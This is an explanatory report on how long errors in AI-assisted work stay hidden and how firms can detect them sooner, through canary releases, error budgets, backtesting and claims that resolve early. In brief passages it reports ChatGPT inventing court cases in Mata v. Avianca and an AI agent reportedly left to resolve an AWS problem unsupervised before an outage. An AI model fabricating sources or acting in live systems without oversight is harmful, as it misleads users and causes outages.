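Under these assumptions, review pays for itself only if faults would otherwise stay hidden for more than about 22 days.

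An error can also suddenly become harder to correct when other work builds on it. In Job 1 (invented), a misfiled invoice gets harder to correct once the firm has paid suppliers from the new records, and harder again once it has filed a tax return based on those records.

Delay also lets errors of the same kind accumulate. Suppose a new version of the model in Job 2 raises the fault rate from 2% to 8%. If every fault stays hidden for one month, the firm accepts 200 changes containing about 16 faults before the first of those faults surfaces. If they stay hidden for six months, it accepts 1,200 changes containing about 96 faults.

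Until a fault surfaces, reviewers can't learn from having missed it. A reviewer who hears the same afternoon that an approved change was faulty can look for that mistake in the next one. If faults take six months to surface, the firm receives no fault reports for six months, however bad the code is. A flat rate of reversals, which a later section discusses, may therefore mean only that nobody has noticed the faults yet.

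### Counting hidden errors

Little's law, a result from the study of queues, gives the average number of errors hidden at any moment:

hidden errors = errors entering per month × average months each stays hidden.

Suppose *r* errors enter each month and stay hidden for *W* months on average. Over a long period of *M* months, *rM* errors enter and spend a total of *rMW* months hidden, so an average of *rW* errors are hidden at any time. This holds even if the delay varies from error to error, as long as the arrival rate and average delay stay steady.

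In Job 2, four faults enter each month if nobody reviews the changes. A review that catches 60% cuts this to 1.6.

| Average delay | Hidden faults without review | Hidden faults with review |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 2 | 0.8 |
| One month | 4 | 1.6 |
| Six months | 24 | 9.6 |

Halving the delay before faults surface reduces the number of hidden faults as much as halving the number that enter. The firm would have more hidden faults with review and a six-month delay than with no review and a one-month delay.

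A few long-lived errors can make up most of the errors hidden at any time. Suppose a firm introduces four faults a month, and that of every 40, 39 surface after a month and one is a security flaw that stays hidden for four years. On average, 3.9 ordinary faults and 4.8 security flaws are then hidden at any time. If some faults never surface, the number of hidden faults keeps growing as long as the firm keeps adding code.

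A firm can estimate both parts of the formula. It can estimate the rate at which faults enter by carefully reviewing a random sample, and the delay by recording when each faulty change went in and when someone reported the fault. These records understate the delay at first, because three months after a firm starts using an agent, no recorded delay can be longer than three months.

AI increases the number of hidden errors if it increases output without reducing the error rate or the delay. In Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, the economist Christian Catalini warns that companies under competitive pressure may deploy AI systems before people have fully checked them, and so accumulate "hidden risk". His argument is based on an economic model, not a count of errors. But a firm that triples its output with the same error rate and delay will, by Little's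 law, have three times as many hidden errors.

### Do late repairs cost many times more?

The Job 2 example assumes that a repair costs $2,000 no matter when it happens. Many programmers would disagree, citing the common rule that bugs cost 10 or even 100 times as much to fix if they are found late.

The rule goes back to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described the effect in 1976 and developed it in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) explains that his curve shows the relative cost of fixing a defect rising with each phase of development. The data came from large projects at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. On large projects, the cost rose about 100-fold before the software was delivered, but Boehm's curve for small projects was flatter.

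Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced nearly every later citation of the rule to this book or to Boehm's related work. The original studies did not publish their individual data points, so nobody can reanalyse them. Participants from Toshiba and IBM reported at industry workshops that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early in development, but they also gave no raw data. A NASA centre found a much smaller difference for some non-critical defects, which took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

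Some of the best-known evidence may not exist. Computer Things (2021), a newsletter by the programmer Hillel Wayne, discusses a popular chart credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". According to *Rubric*, an online investigation of the claim, the institute was a corporate training programme, and any project data behind the chart would date from 1981 or earlier.

In *Diseased disciplines*, the programmer Laurent Bossavit describes a chart from a 1999 presentation by Robert Grady that many writers cited but did not reproduce correctly. They cited it to show that an early mistake costs more to fix the later someone finds it. But the chart covered defects found after release, and compared their costs by when developers had made the mistakes. Bossavit also found that the study in an earlier article by Grady, probably the same study, had not accurately recorded repair times and had used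 averages from other studies instead.

Because the evidence for the rule was weak, Menzies and colleagues tested it on 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, online shops and medical devices. The developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded when each defect arose and when they removed it. The table shows median times to find, fix and recheck a defect.

| Origin of the defect | Found in the first review | Found in late testing |
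|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes | 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes | 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

Almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was planning errors, which took a median of 24 minutes to resolve during unit testing, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review.

The study has important limits. All the projects used the Team Software Process, which includes reviews at every stage and might itself keep the effort of late repairs low. The analysis does not account for how serious each defect was. The data also stop at delivery, though Menzies and colleagues reply that Boehm's steep rise began before delivery, so it should have appeared in their data.

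The results from Menzies and colleagues don't rule out a moderate increase in repair time. For requirements errors, the slowest tenth of repairs took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing, but the times varied too widely for this difference to be significant. They conclude only that errors found later don't always take longer to repair, and suggest that the pattern may still hold for very large systems.

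Wayne tentatively believes that bugs found late do take longer to fix, because of the kind of bugs they tend to be. The bugs that take longest to fix tend to be design problems, such as two features that interfere with each other. If these are also the hardest to notice, bugs found late will take longer to fix on average, even if delay doesn't make any particular bug harder to fix.

Finding errors early also costs money. ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* points out that some coding mistakes show up only when developers combine the parts of a program, and looking for them earlier may cost more than it saves.

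For a firm like the one in Job 2, the harm a fault does while it is live probably matters more than any rise in the repair bill. If a six-month delay raised the repair cost from $2,000 to $4,000, the fault's total cost would rise only from $20,000 to $22,000.

### How long problems stay in AI-written code

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) tracked problems in AI-written code after it entered real projects. They collected 302,579 commits (recorded sets of code changes) from 6,299 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Each project had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. The commits showed explicit signs that GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin had worked on them.

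For each commit, they ran static analysis on the code before and after the change. Static analysis tools search for suspicious patterns without running the program. About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and the tools found 484,366 problems in all:

- **Code smells (89.3%)** make code harder to maintain, such as variables that nothing uses.
- **Correctness issues (6.0%)** can make a program fail, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist.
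- **Security issues (4.7%)** are risky patterns that an attacker might exploit, now or after later changes.

The 28,931 correctness issues came from 1,650 commits, an average of about 18 each. As with errors in agents' logs, a reviewer who finds one such issue has good reason to look for more.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether each problem was still present in the latest version of its project. Of the 464,900 problems they could track, 22.7% were still present.

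| Time since the problem entered | Problems tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

The share of problems that remain is about the same for those under three months old and those over nine months old. If developers removed problems at a steady pace, far fewer of the oldest ones would remain. The similar shares therefore suggest that most of the problems that disappear do so in the first few months, while the rest tend to stay. The groups contain different projects and commits, so the comparison isn't exact.

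Even errors that crash a program can last for weeks if few people run the affected code. In Firecrawl, a tool for collecting web pages, Devin added a reference to an undefined variable that would crash one function whenever anyone called it. The maintainer fixed it 42 days later. In another project, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in December 2024, and it was still in the code when Liu and colleagues checked.

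The number of surviving problems rose from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. The number of AI-written commits also grew sharply, so this rise does not show that problems were lasting longer.

Liu and colleagues don't compare AI-written code with human code because they had no reliable way to identify code written without AI. Earlier studies found that code smells in human-written software also last a long time. Two of the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 14% of reported problems were false alarms and about 15% had the wrong survival label. The tracking also counts a problem as gone if someone deletes or rewrites the whole file, even if nobody had noticed it.

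Developers may also know about a problem, such as an unused variable, and leave it because it does no harm. The 22.7% figure therefore measures how many problems stay in the code, not how long developers take to discover them.

Static analysis also misses many of the errors that matter most, such as a wrong customer fee in otherwise tidy code. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and found that functional bugs, in which code doesn't do what it should, were among the types reported most often. Liu and colleagues' data can't be used to infer how long such bugs last.

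### Security flaws that last for years

Security researchers have measured longer delays, mostly in code that people wrote before AI assistants existed. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) studied 11 open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* Flaws lasted about four years on average before developers found and fixed them, according to TU Darmstadt's *Paper accepted at USENIX Security '22*. The average was about two years in the browser project Chromium and seven in OpenSSL, which many websites use for encryption.

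Other studies measure slightly different things but also find long delays. In *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, half the flaws stayed unfixed for more than a year. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) measured the time from the first release with a flaw to the first release without it, and found averages of 847 to 1,473 days across collections of software packages.

GitHub's *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) breaks the delay into stages. A flaw typically went undetected for 218 weeks. Developers then took 4.4 weeks to find and release a fix, and alerting users took another 10 weeks. Projects that applied the fix typically did so within a week. The undetected period therefore made up about 93% of the total. GitHub says its method probably overstates the 218 weeks, because it counts every version that a fix lists as possibly affected.

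These averages are also biased in the other direction because they leave out old flaws that no one has found yet. The AI-written code in Liu and colleagues' study is too recent to show whether its security flaws will last as long.

In October 2026, PHP's developers fixed two flaws that let an attacker run code on some web servers. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that independent analysis traced the earliest affected code to PHP 5.4.0, released in 2012. The weakness was therefore about 14 years old when it was fixed, though PHP's developers have not stated the full range of affected versions.

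For the last two of those years, PHP's maintainers knew about the underlying problem, which arose when a PHP process ran out of memory. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) says the maintainers didn't see it as an immediate concern and had trouble finding a fix that would not break other people's extensions. Work on a fix "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months", according to *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

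The flaws became more dangerous when AI tools made them easier to exploit. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that in 2024 people had judged some of the underlying issues too complex to exploit. In early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif built working exploits using both AI and human expertise. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on October 17, four days before the fix.

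Harm can also take time to discover. In *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the founder of the security firm Dvuln told Information Age that confirmed break-ins usually surface weeks or months later, after investigations end. A lack of confirmed victims in the first week was therefore weak evidence that nobody had broken in.

AI can also help people find old flaws sooner. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) describes a separate flaw that Calif found by combining AI models with human expertise.

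### Invented cases in a court filing

The delay was much shorter in *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known 2023 injury case in New York, because the airline's lawyers had a strong reason to check. On March 1, the plaintiff's lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Two weeks later, the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions.

The plaintiff's lawyers did not begin to admit what had happened until late May. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted it soon after the airline's response. Like PHP's maintainers, they were warned long before they dealt with the problem, and quick feedback helps only if people act on it.

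The firm in Job 3 (invented) has no opposing lawyer reading its market report. Unless the firm assigns someone to look up the claims, false ones could stay in its plans permanently, or until the decision based on the report goes wrong.

### Inspecting before a fault does harm

Maintenance engineers use the delay-time model to decide how often to inspect machines. A worn bearing, for example, may run hot for weeks before it seizes, and an inspection during that window can find the fault before it does any harm. The window starts when a fault becomes detectable and ends when it causes harm, so it differs from the feedback delay.

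If the window between a fault appearing and causing harm always has the same length, inspections spaced no further apart than that will catch every fault, provided they never miss one that is present. Suppose the window is 10 days and inspections are 30 days apart. Each inspection catches only the faults that appeared in the previous 10 days, so two-thirds of faults cause harm.

Real windows vary, and some are very short. If their lengths follow an exponential distribution with average *m*, and inspections are *T* apart, the share of faults that cause harm is

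1 − (*m*/*T*) × (1 − e^(−*T*/*m*)).

Another kind of fault in Job 2 (invented) first puts wrong amounts in the accounts, then causes $5,000 of harm when the service pays out the money, on average 10 days later. Four such faults appear each month. An inspection compares the accounts with the fee schedule, finds every fault present and costs $200.

| Days between inspections | Faults causing harm if the window is always 10 days | Faults causing harm if windows vary | Monthly cost if windows vary |
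|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% | $7,000 |
| 3 | 0% | 14% | $4,700 |
| 5 | 0% | 21% | $5,500 |
| 10 | 0% | 37% | $8,000 |
| 30 | 67% | 68% | $13,900 |

With a fixed window, the firm could prevent all the harm by inspecting every 10 days, at $600 a month. With variable windows, that schedule would let more than a third of the faults cause harm, and inspecting every three days costs the least.

When inspections are frequent, the best interval is close to √(2*mc*/*H*), where *c* is the cost of an inspection and *H* is the daily harm without inspections. Here that is about two and a half days. The formula for how often to save work in case of a crash has the same square-root form, because in both cases a longer interval lowers the cost of inspecting or saving but raises the expected loss.

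Inspections have to be more frequent if each one misses some faults. If each catches 60% of the faults present, two inspections within the window catch 84%, and five catch 99%. These figures, like those for repeated checks on one output, hold only if the misses are independent.

The length of the window can also change. When PHP's maintainers learned of the memory problem in 2024, human attackers seemed unlikely to exploit it. Better AI tools then shortened the time the maintainers had to fix it. So a firm should not assume that a window measured for past security flaws will hold for new ones.

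### When the decision can't wait for the result

In Job 3 (invented), the firm will find out after 18 months how its decision turned out. But it has much less time to catch a false claim. Someone can start looking up the claims the day the report arrives, and the checking has to be done before the firm makes its first commitment that it can't easily undo. If that commitment is a five-year lease, to be signed in six weeks, the firm has until then to check all 60 claims.

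Some errors become detectable only after a firm has committed itself, so no inspection schedule can catch them in time. Suppose an AI-written report forecasts that demand will grow by 8% a year. The firm can check the figures and reasoning behind the forecast, but it can't yet compare the forecast with actual demand.

The firm can still limit its loss from a wrong forecast. Suppose the landlord offers the right to leave the lease after 18 months for an extra $60,000, and leaving would save $300,000 if the forecast proves wrong. The extra payment is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong forecast is above 20%. The break-even error rate for a check is calculated the same way, with the cost of checking in place of the $60,000.

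The firm could also wait if it can learn something useful in the meantime. Three more months of sales figures might show whether demand is growing, but a competitor might take the site. If waiting costs more than the new figures are likely to save, the firm should decide now and choose a commitment it can reverse.

The long delay also makes it hard to learn how reliable the agent's reports are. If the firm makes one decision a quarter from such reports, it will make five more before it sees the result of the first, and it will wait almost four years for the tenth result. Even if all ten decisions turn out well and the firm can tell that the reports were the reason, it could be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 26%. By then, the firm will probably be using a different model, and the record may no longer apply.

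## Getting the signal sooner

A firm can learn about a fault before anyone complains. Reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, give a new version of the software to a few users first and watch what happens. Many faults then show up within hours instead of weeks.

### Releasing to a few users first

Engineers call this a canary release, after the caged birds that warned miners of poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the usual steps:

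1. Send a small share of real traffic to the new version (the canary) and leave the rest on the old one (the control).
2. Compare the two on a few chosen measures, such as the share of requests that fail.
3. If the canary does clearly worse, return all traffic to the old version. Software can do this automatically.
4. Otherwise, give the new version more traffic and compare again, until everyone has it.

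In Google's example, a faulty version fails 20% of requests. If it gets only 5% of the traffic, the overall failure rate is 1%. That could pass for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to count failures separately for each version.

Both versions should run at the same time. If engineers replace the old version completely and compare Monday with Sunday, they can't tell a fault from a normal change in usage. A canary that runs overnight can also miss faults that appear only under heavy load.

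Google suggests watching at most a dozen measures, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. If the limits on these measures are too strict, good releases set off alarms and engineers start to ignore the alarms. Limits that are too loose let bad releases through.

The navigation app Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen recommend canary releases as a safeguard as AI writes more of the code. Their company, CloudKitchens, uses canaries for over 80% of its service releases.

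### A fault in one payment in 1,000

Suppose the payment service in Job 2, an invented example, handles 100,000 payments a day, and a new version breaks one payment in 1,000. By the rule of three, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one broken payment in the new version's first 3,000. If the new version gets 1% of payments, it takes three days to reach that number.

Releasing to everyone would expose the fault sooner, after about 43 minutes, but the canary limits the harm while people respond. If engineers need a day to trace the first complaint to the new version and withdraw it, a full release breaks about 100 more payments and the canary breaks one more.

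A firm with 200 changes a month has to bundle them because of the three-day wait and Google's advice to run only one canary at a time. In the table, each canary runs until it has handled 3,000 payments, and 2% of changes are faulty.

| Share of payments | Length of canary | Releases per month | Changes per release | Releases containing a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 10 | 20 | 33% |
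| 3% | 1 day | 30 | About 7 | 13% |
| 10% | 7 hours | 100 | 2 | 4% |

When a release of 20 changes fails, engineers have to withdraw all 20 and work out which one caused the failure. The one-day canary looks like the best compromise because it covers every hour of the day and keeps the bundles fairly small.

These times assume that a broken payment stands out, but card payments also fail for ordinary reasons, such as an expired card. If 1% of payments fail on the old version and 1.1% on the new one, the canary needs about 112,000 payments to have a 95% chance of revealing the difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the versions don't differ. At 1% of traffic, that takes 112 days. The firm can avoid most of this wait by choosing a measure that should always be zero, such as the number of customers charged twice.

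### Faults that staged release misses

A canary reveals faults that are common, appear quickly and affect the chosen measures. The table shows what would happen to some other faults in Job 2 if the new version ran for three days on 1% of payments and engineers counted only failed payments.

| Fault in the new version (invented) | Chance of seeing it | A better way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| One payment in 100,000 fails | 3% | Keep comparing versions as the share grows |
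| The fee is slightly too high | None, because the payments succeed | Compare fees with the schedule |
| Refunds fail 30 days after payment | None | Test with the clock moved forward |
| The year-end close fails | None, except at year end | Run the close on a copy of the records |

Engineers can also copy real payments to the new version and discard its results, which would reveal the wrong fee without charging anyone. They have to isolate the copy carefully. Google warns that simulated traffic can cause a billing system to charge real customers.

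Google Cloud had an outage in June 2025 after a staged release that had seemed to go well. According to the company's incident report, which Willison quotes, engineers released new code region by region from May 29, but the faulty part ran only when triggered by a certain kind of policy setting. No region had that setting during the rollout. On June 12, someone added it, and the system copied it around the world almost instantly. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished rolling out a switch to turn off the faulty part within 40, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. Settings and data can break a service as badly as code can, so they need staged release too.

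Microsoft's email outage of November 12, 2026 took longer to develop. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reports that Microsoft rolled out a fix worldwide over several weeks from July, and that it ran for more than three months without trouble. Then a transfer of traffic from Teams, the company's chat service, coincided with peak hours while 14% of server capacity was offline. The load triggered a defect that tests on less powerful machines had missed. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* explains that the outage lasted almost 24 hours partly because the normal rollback tools could not quickly reverse a change that was months old. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause.

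Faults that stay hidden for months make up a large part of all hidden faults at any given time, by Little's law, and a three-day canary doesn't catch them. A separate off switch for each new feature remains useful long after release.

### Error budgets and AI-assisted teams

Engineers also have to agree on how many failures they will accept. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out Google's approach for an imaginary online game. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the error budget is the other 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million requests. When failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service meets its target again. The team must also write a review of any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. The policy restricts releases because changes cause roughly 70%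 of Google's outages.

The service in Job 2 (invented) handles 2.8 million payments in four weeks, so a 99.99% target allows 280 broken payments. If a new version broke one payment in 1,000 and everyone had it, the service would reach that limit in under three days. If the new version handled only 1% of traffic, it would break about three payments in three days.

An error budget also slows a team down if AI increases its output faster than its reliability. If the team ships three times as many changes with the same fault rate, it will use its budget about three times as fast. But the budget counts only failures that someone has noticed, so unnoticed wrong fees won't stop releases.

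Surveys suggest that teams using AI need such a brake. The 2025 survey by DORA, a Google research programme on software delivery, found that 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day, according to RedMonk (2025). Greater AI use was associated with lower output in 2024 and higher output in 2025, but with less stable releases in both years. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) suggests that teams have adapted for speed but their underlying systems have not caught up. These are correlations, so some of the instability may have other causes.

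The size of the effect is uncertain. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) summarises a 2026 DORA report in which the modelled share of changes that fail rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI, and monthly incidents rise by nearly 60%. The higher failure rate alone would raise incidents by only 20%, so the rest would fit a team that also ships about a third more changes. The same post gives a 242% rise in incidents per pull request (a proposed code change), which *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) credits to the company Faros AI. Faros AI studied about 22,000 developers and found the rise on teams that used AI heavily. A 20% rise in the failure rate and a 242% rise in incidents per pull request can't both describe a typical team.

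Security fixes, which Thurgood's policy exempts from the freeze, can also cause outages. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a spokesperson for US Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly implemented patches to outages at several large banks and in an internal system at the National Security Agency. AI tools had found flaws faster than staff could test the repairs, and delaying the patches would have given attackers time to exploit the flaws.

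Even an urgent patch can usually go through a short canary. In Job 2, an hour at 10% of traffic covers about 420 payments, which gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the patch breaks one payment in 140. A canary that short would catch a patch that takes down a whole service.

### AI advice and an outage at Amazon

Amazon's retail site had several serious outages in one week in March 2026. One lasted six hours and kept millions of customers from checking out, seeing prices or using their accounts, according to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*. Such failures are obvious at once, but any common cause is harder to see. An internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the *Financial Times*. Someone removed that line before the meeting the document was prepared for.

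Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon adds that its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more of the site than it should have, which is the kind of spread that staged release is meant to limit.

The Decoder reports that Amazon's junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted code change, but Amazon denies introducing new approval rules and says it updated its internal guidance.

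Amazon's response to an earlier incident is clearer. In December 2025, an outage affected a cost-reporting service in one region of AWS, its cloud business. An employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, while Amazon blamed access controls that a person had misconfigured. *The Stack* reported that Amazon then required peer review for access to live systems.

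Senior approval might not have prevented the March incident, because the reviewer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date. A firm could learn more by recording which changes involved AI, including those a person made on AI advice, and comparing the failure rates of these changes with those of others. That would have let Amazon test the claim in the deleted line.

### Testing on past cases

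The firm in Job 3 (invented) can't sign 1% of a lease as a trial, but it can test its agent on old decisions whose results it already knows. It gives the agent the documents that were available at the time, asks for a report, and compares the report with what happened. Forecasters call this backtesting, and it can produce dozens of results in a day.

The test is fair only if the results are hidden from the agent, and they can leak to an AI model in several ways. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the choice of question can give away the answer. Suppose someone in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can already know the answer only if it is no. Likewise, if the firm in Job 3 uses only past shops that are still open, an agent that always predicts survival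 will look accurate.

Web searches can also leak answers. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for information on about 390 forecasting questions, using only pages dated before each question opened. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages had changed since their listed date. One article from 2016 had a sidebar reporting a missile launch in 2023, which settled a question from 2021.

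El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect with the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a model scored 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that leaked strong hints or the answer. They had chosen only questions with at least one revealing page, so the effect on an average question would be smaller. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that uses a second model to look for leaks in search results. In an audited sample, that model caught 16 leaks and missed nine, but allowing for the flagged questions changed the system's Brier score by no more than 0.001. How much search distorts a test apparently depends on the search tool and the screening. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web instead, but they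 did not test this.

Saved pages don't remove what the model learned in training. Researchers often look for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, found this comparison unreliable. They scored five leading models only on events after their cutoffs, which the models could not have memorised, and four still did clearly better on the earlier of these events. A model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff, and this produces the same pattern as leaked answers.

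Zhang and Stadie also calculate how much a vague memory of the result helps a forecast. Suppose a forecast made without that memory gives a 40% chance to something that then happens. The error is 0.6 and the Brier score is 0.36. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error halves to 0.3 and the score falls to 0.09. In general, moving a fraction *w* of the way to the truth removes a fraction *w*(2 − *w*) of the score, so moving halfway gives 75% of the benefit of knowing the answer.

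To test this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same documents, except that one copy's documents stated the results of forecasting questions. That copy's advantage grew with the number of documents per question. With 64 documents, the advantage was about 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of questions as on the easiest. A backtest can therefore overstate an agent's skill most on surprising results, which a firm would most like to foresee. They propose comparing the model with a clean reference, such as a similar model whose training ended earlier.

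*Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five AI trading agents on market data from 2021 and from late 2024, after the underlying model's training cutoff. All did much worse in the later period, and one agent's Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to risk, fell by 56%. The model's memory of 2021 prices could explain the drop, but so could other differences between the two periods, even though the researchers chose similar market conditions.

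The 18-month delay in Job 3 makes clean cases especially rare. Suppose the model's training data ends in June 2026 and the firm tests it in December. Only results that arrived after June are missing from the training data, and they come from decisions made between December 2024 and June 2025. The training data therefore covers at least the first 12 months after each decision. To avoid this, the firm would have to use decisions made after June 2026 and wait until 2028 for the results. Backtesting is much more useful for questions that resolve within weeks.

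### Early indicators

When the final result is slow, people often measure something that comes before it, which doctors call a surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993), in *Surrogate endpoints*, gives blood pressure as one that works. Lowering it doesn't make a patient feel better, but trials have shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. A trial of a new blood-pressure drug can therefore measure blood pressure instead of waiting for those outcomes.

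Irregular heartbeats seemed to be an equally good indicator. Many patients have extra beats after a heart attack, and these can develop into a fatal loss of rhythm, so drugs that suppressed them seemed likely to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave 755 patients one of two such drugs and 743 a placebo, and it ended early, after an average of 10 months. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, patients on the drugs were 3.6 times as likely to die of irregular heartbeats and 2.5 times as likely to die of any cause.

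The drugs improved the indicator and made the result worse. An indicator can predict a result well until someone acts to change the indicator, because the action may affect the result in other ways. The evidence for blood pressure is better because researchers lowered it and then counted heart attacks and strokes.

In Job 3, the firm might use customer enquiries as an early sign of demand at a new site. A large discount will bring in more enquiries, but they may no longer predict sales at full price. The firm should check how well enquiries predicted sales at earlier sites where it ran similar offers, and keep recording sales so that it notices if enquiries stop predicting them.

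### Splitting a forecast into claims that resolve sooner

A long forecast usually depends on things that become known earlier, so it can be split into shorter-term claims. Paleka and colleagues advise testing forecasters only on questions where every possible answer can be checked by the time of the test, and the same rule helps in choosing these claims. "Demand will be strong this spring" fails the rule because nobody has said what would count as weak. The table splits up the growth forecast in Job 3, where the firm has to sign the lease in six weeks.

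| Claim in the report (invented) | Known after | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| At least 200 local customers will pay a deposit | 4 weeks | Don't sign the lease |
| No rival will open within a mile | 3 months | Delay hiring |
| Sales will be 8% higher than a year earlier | 12 months | Prepare to leave the lease at 18 months |

Only the deposits can affect the decision to sign. Early sales figures would be of little use, because growth of 8% a year adds only about 2% in the first three months. If sales normally vary by 5% from quarter to quarter, the firm could not distinguish that growth from no growth.

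Short-term claims also let the firm learn sooner how far to trust the agent. If each quarterly report also contained five claims that resolve within three months, the firm would have ten results after six months instead of after almost four years. Claims from the same report may all fail for the same reason, so these ten results would be weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

The agent should give each claim a probability, so that the firm can check its confidence as well as its accuracy. Suppose it gives 20 claims an 80% chance each, and only 11 come true. If the 80% figure were right and the claims were independent, 11 or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time. The firm has good reason to distrust the agent's confidence in its 18-month forecast, long before that forecast resolves. If 16 come true, the agent is well calibrated on short-term claims so far, but its long-term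 forecasts may still be worse.

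## How people check AI work in practice

Most of the worked examples assume that a reviewer catches 60% of faults, however many changes arrive. Studies from 2026 show that when AI multiplies the number of changes, reviewers write about as many comments as before, spread over more code, and let more work through unread. The number of extra errors they miss is harder to measure, because a missed error usually has no visible effect on the day of the review.

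### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave engineers a year to double the number of code changes they completed each month, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of changes were labeled as AI-written.

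The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table applies these shares to 1,000 changes before the increase and 3,100 after it, so the counts are approximate.

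| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 390 | 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | 990 |

Reviewers commented on more changes, roughly in line with the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment doubled. Approval without comment can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the number of changes that nobody reviewed also rose ninefold.

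Reviewers did not review AI-written code more lightly than other code. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, AI-labelled changes were as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments, and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to acceptance. The decline in human review therefore seems to be due more to a shortage of time than to special trust in AI.

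Two warning signs stayed flat. Reversals did not grow as a share of all changes. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to start a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. This counts against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues give several reasons why it does not rule out slower harm:

- The company decides which changes get the AI label, and may apply it to safer ones.
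- Both signs are short-term, and both miss undiscovered defects, production incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain.
- The records do not show which files each change touched, so nobody could match a fix to the change it repaired.
- The share of reversals shrinks when the number of changes grows.

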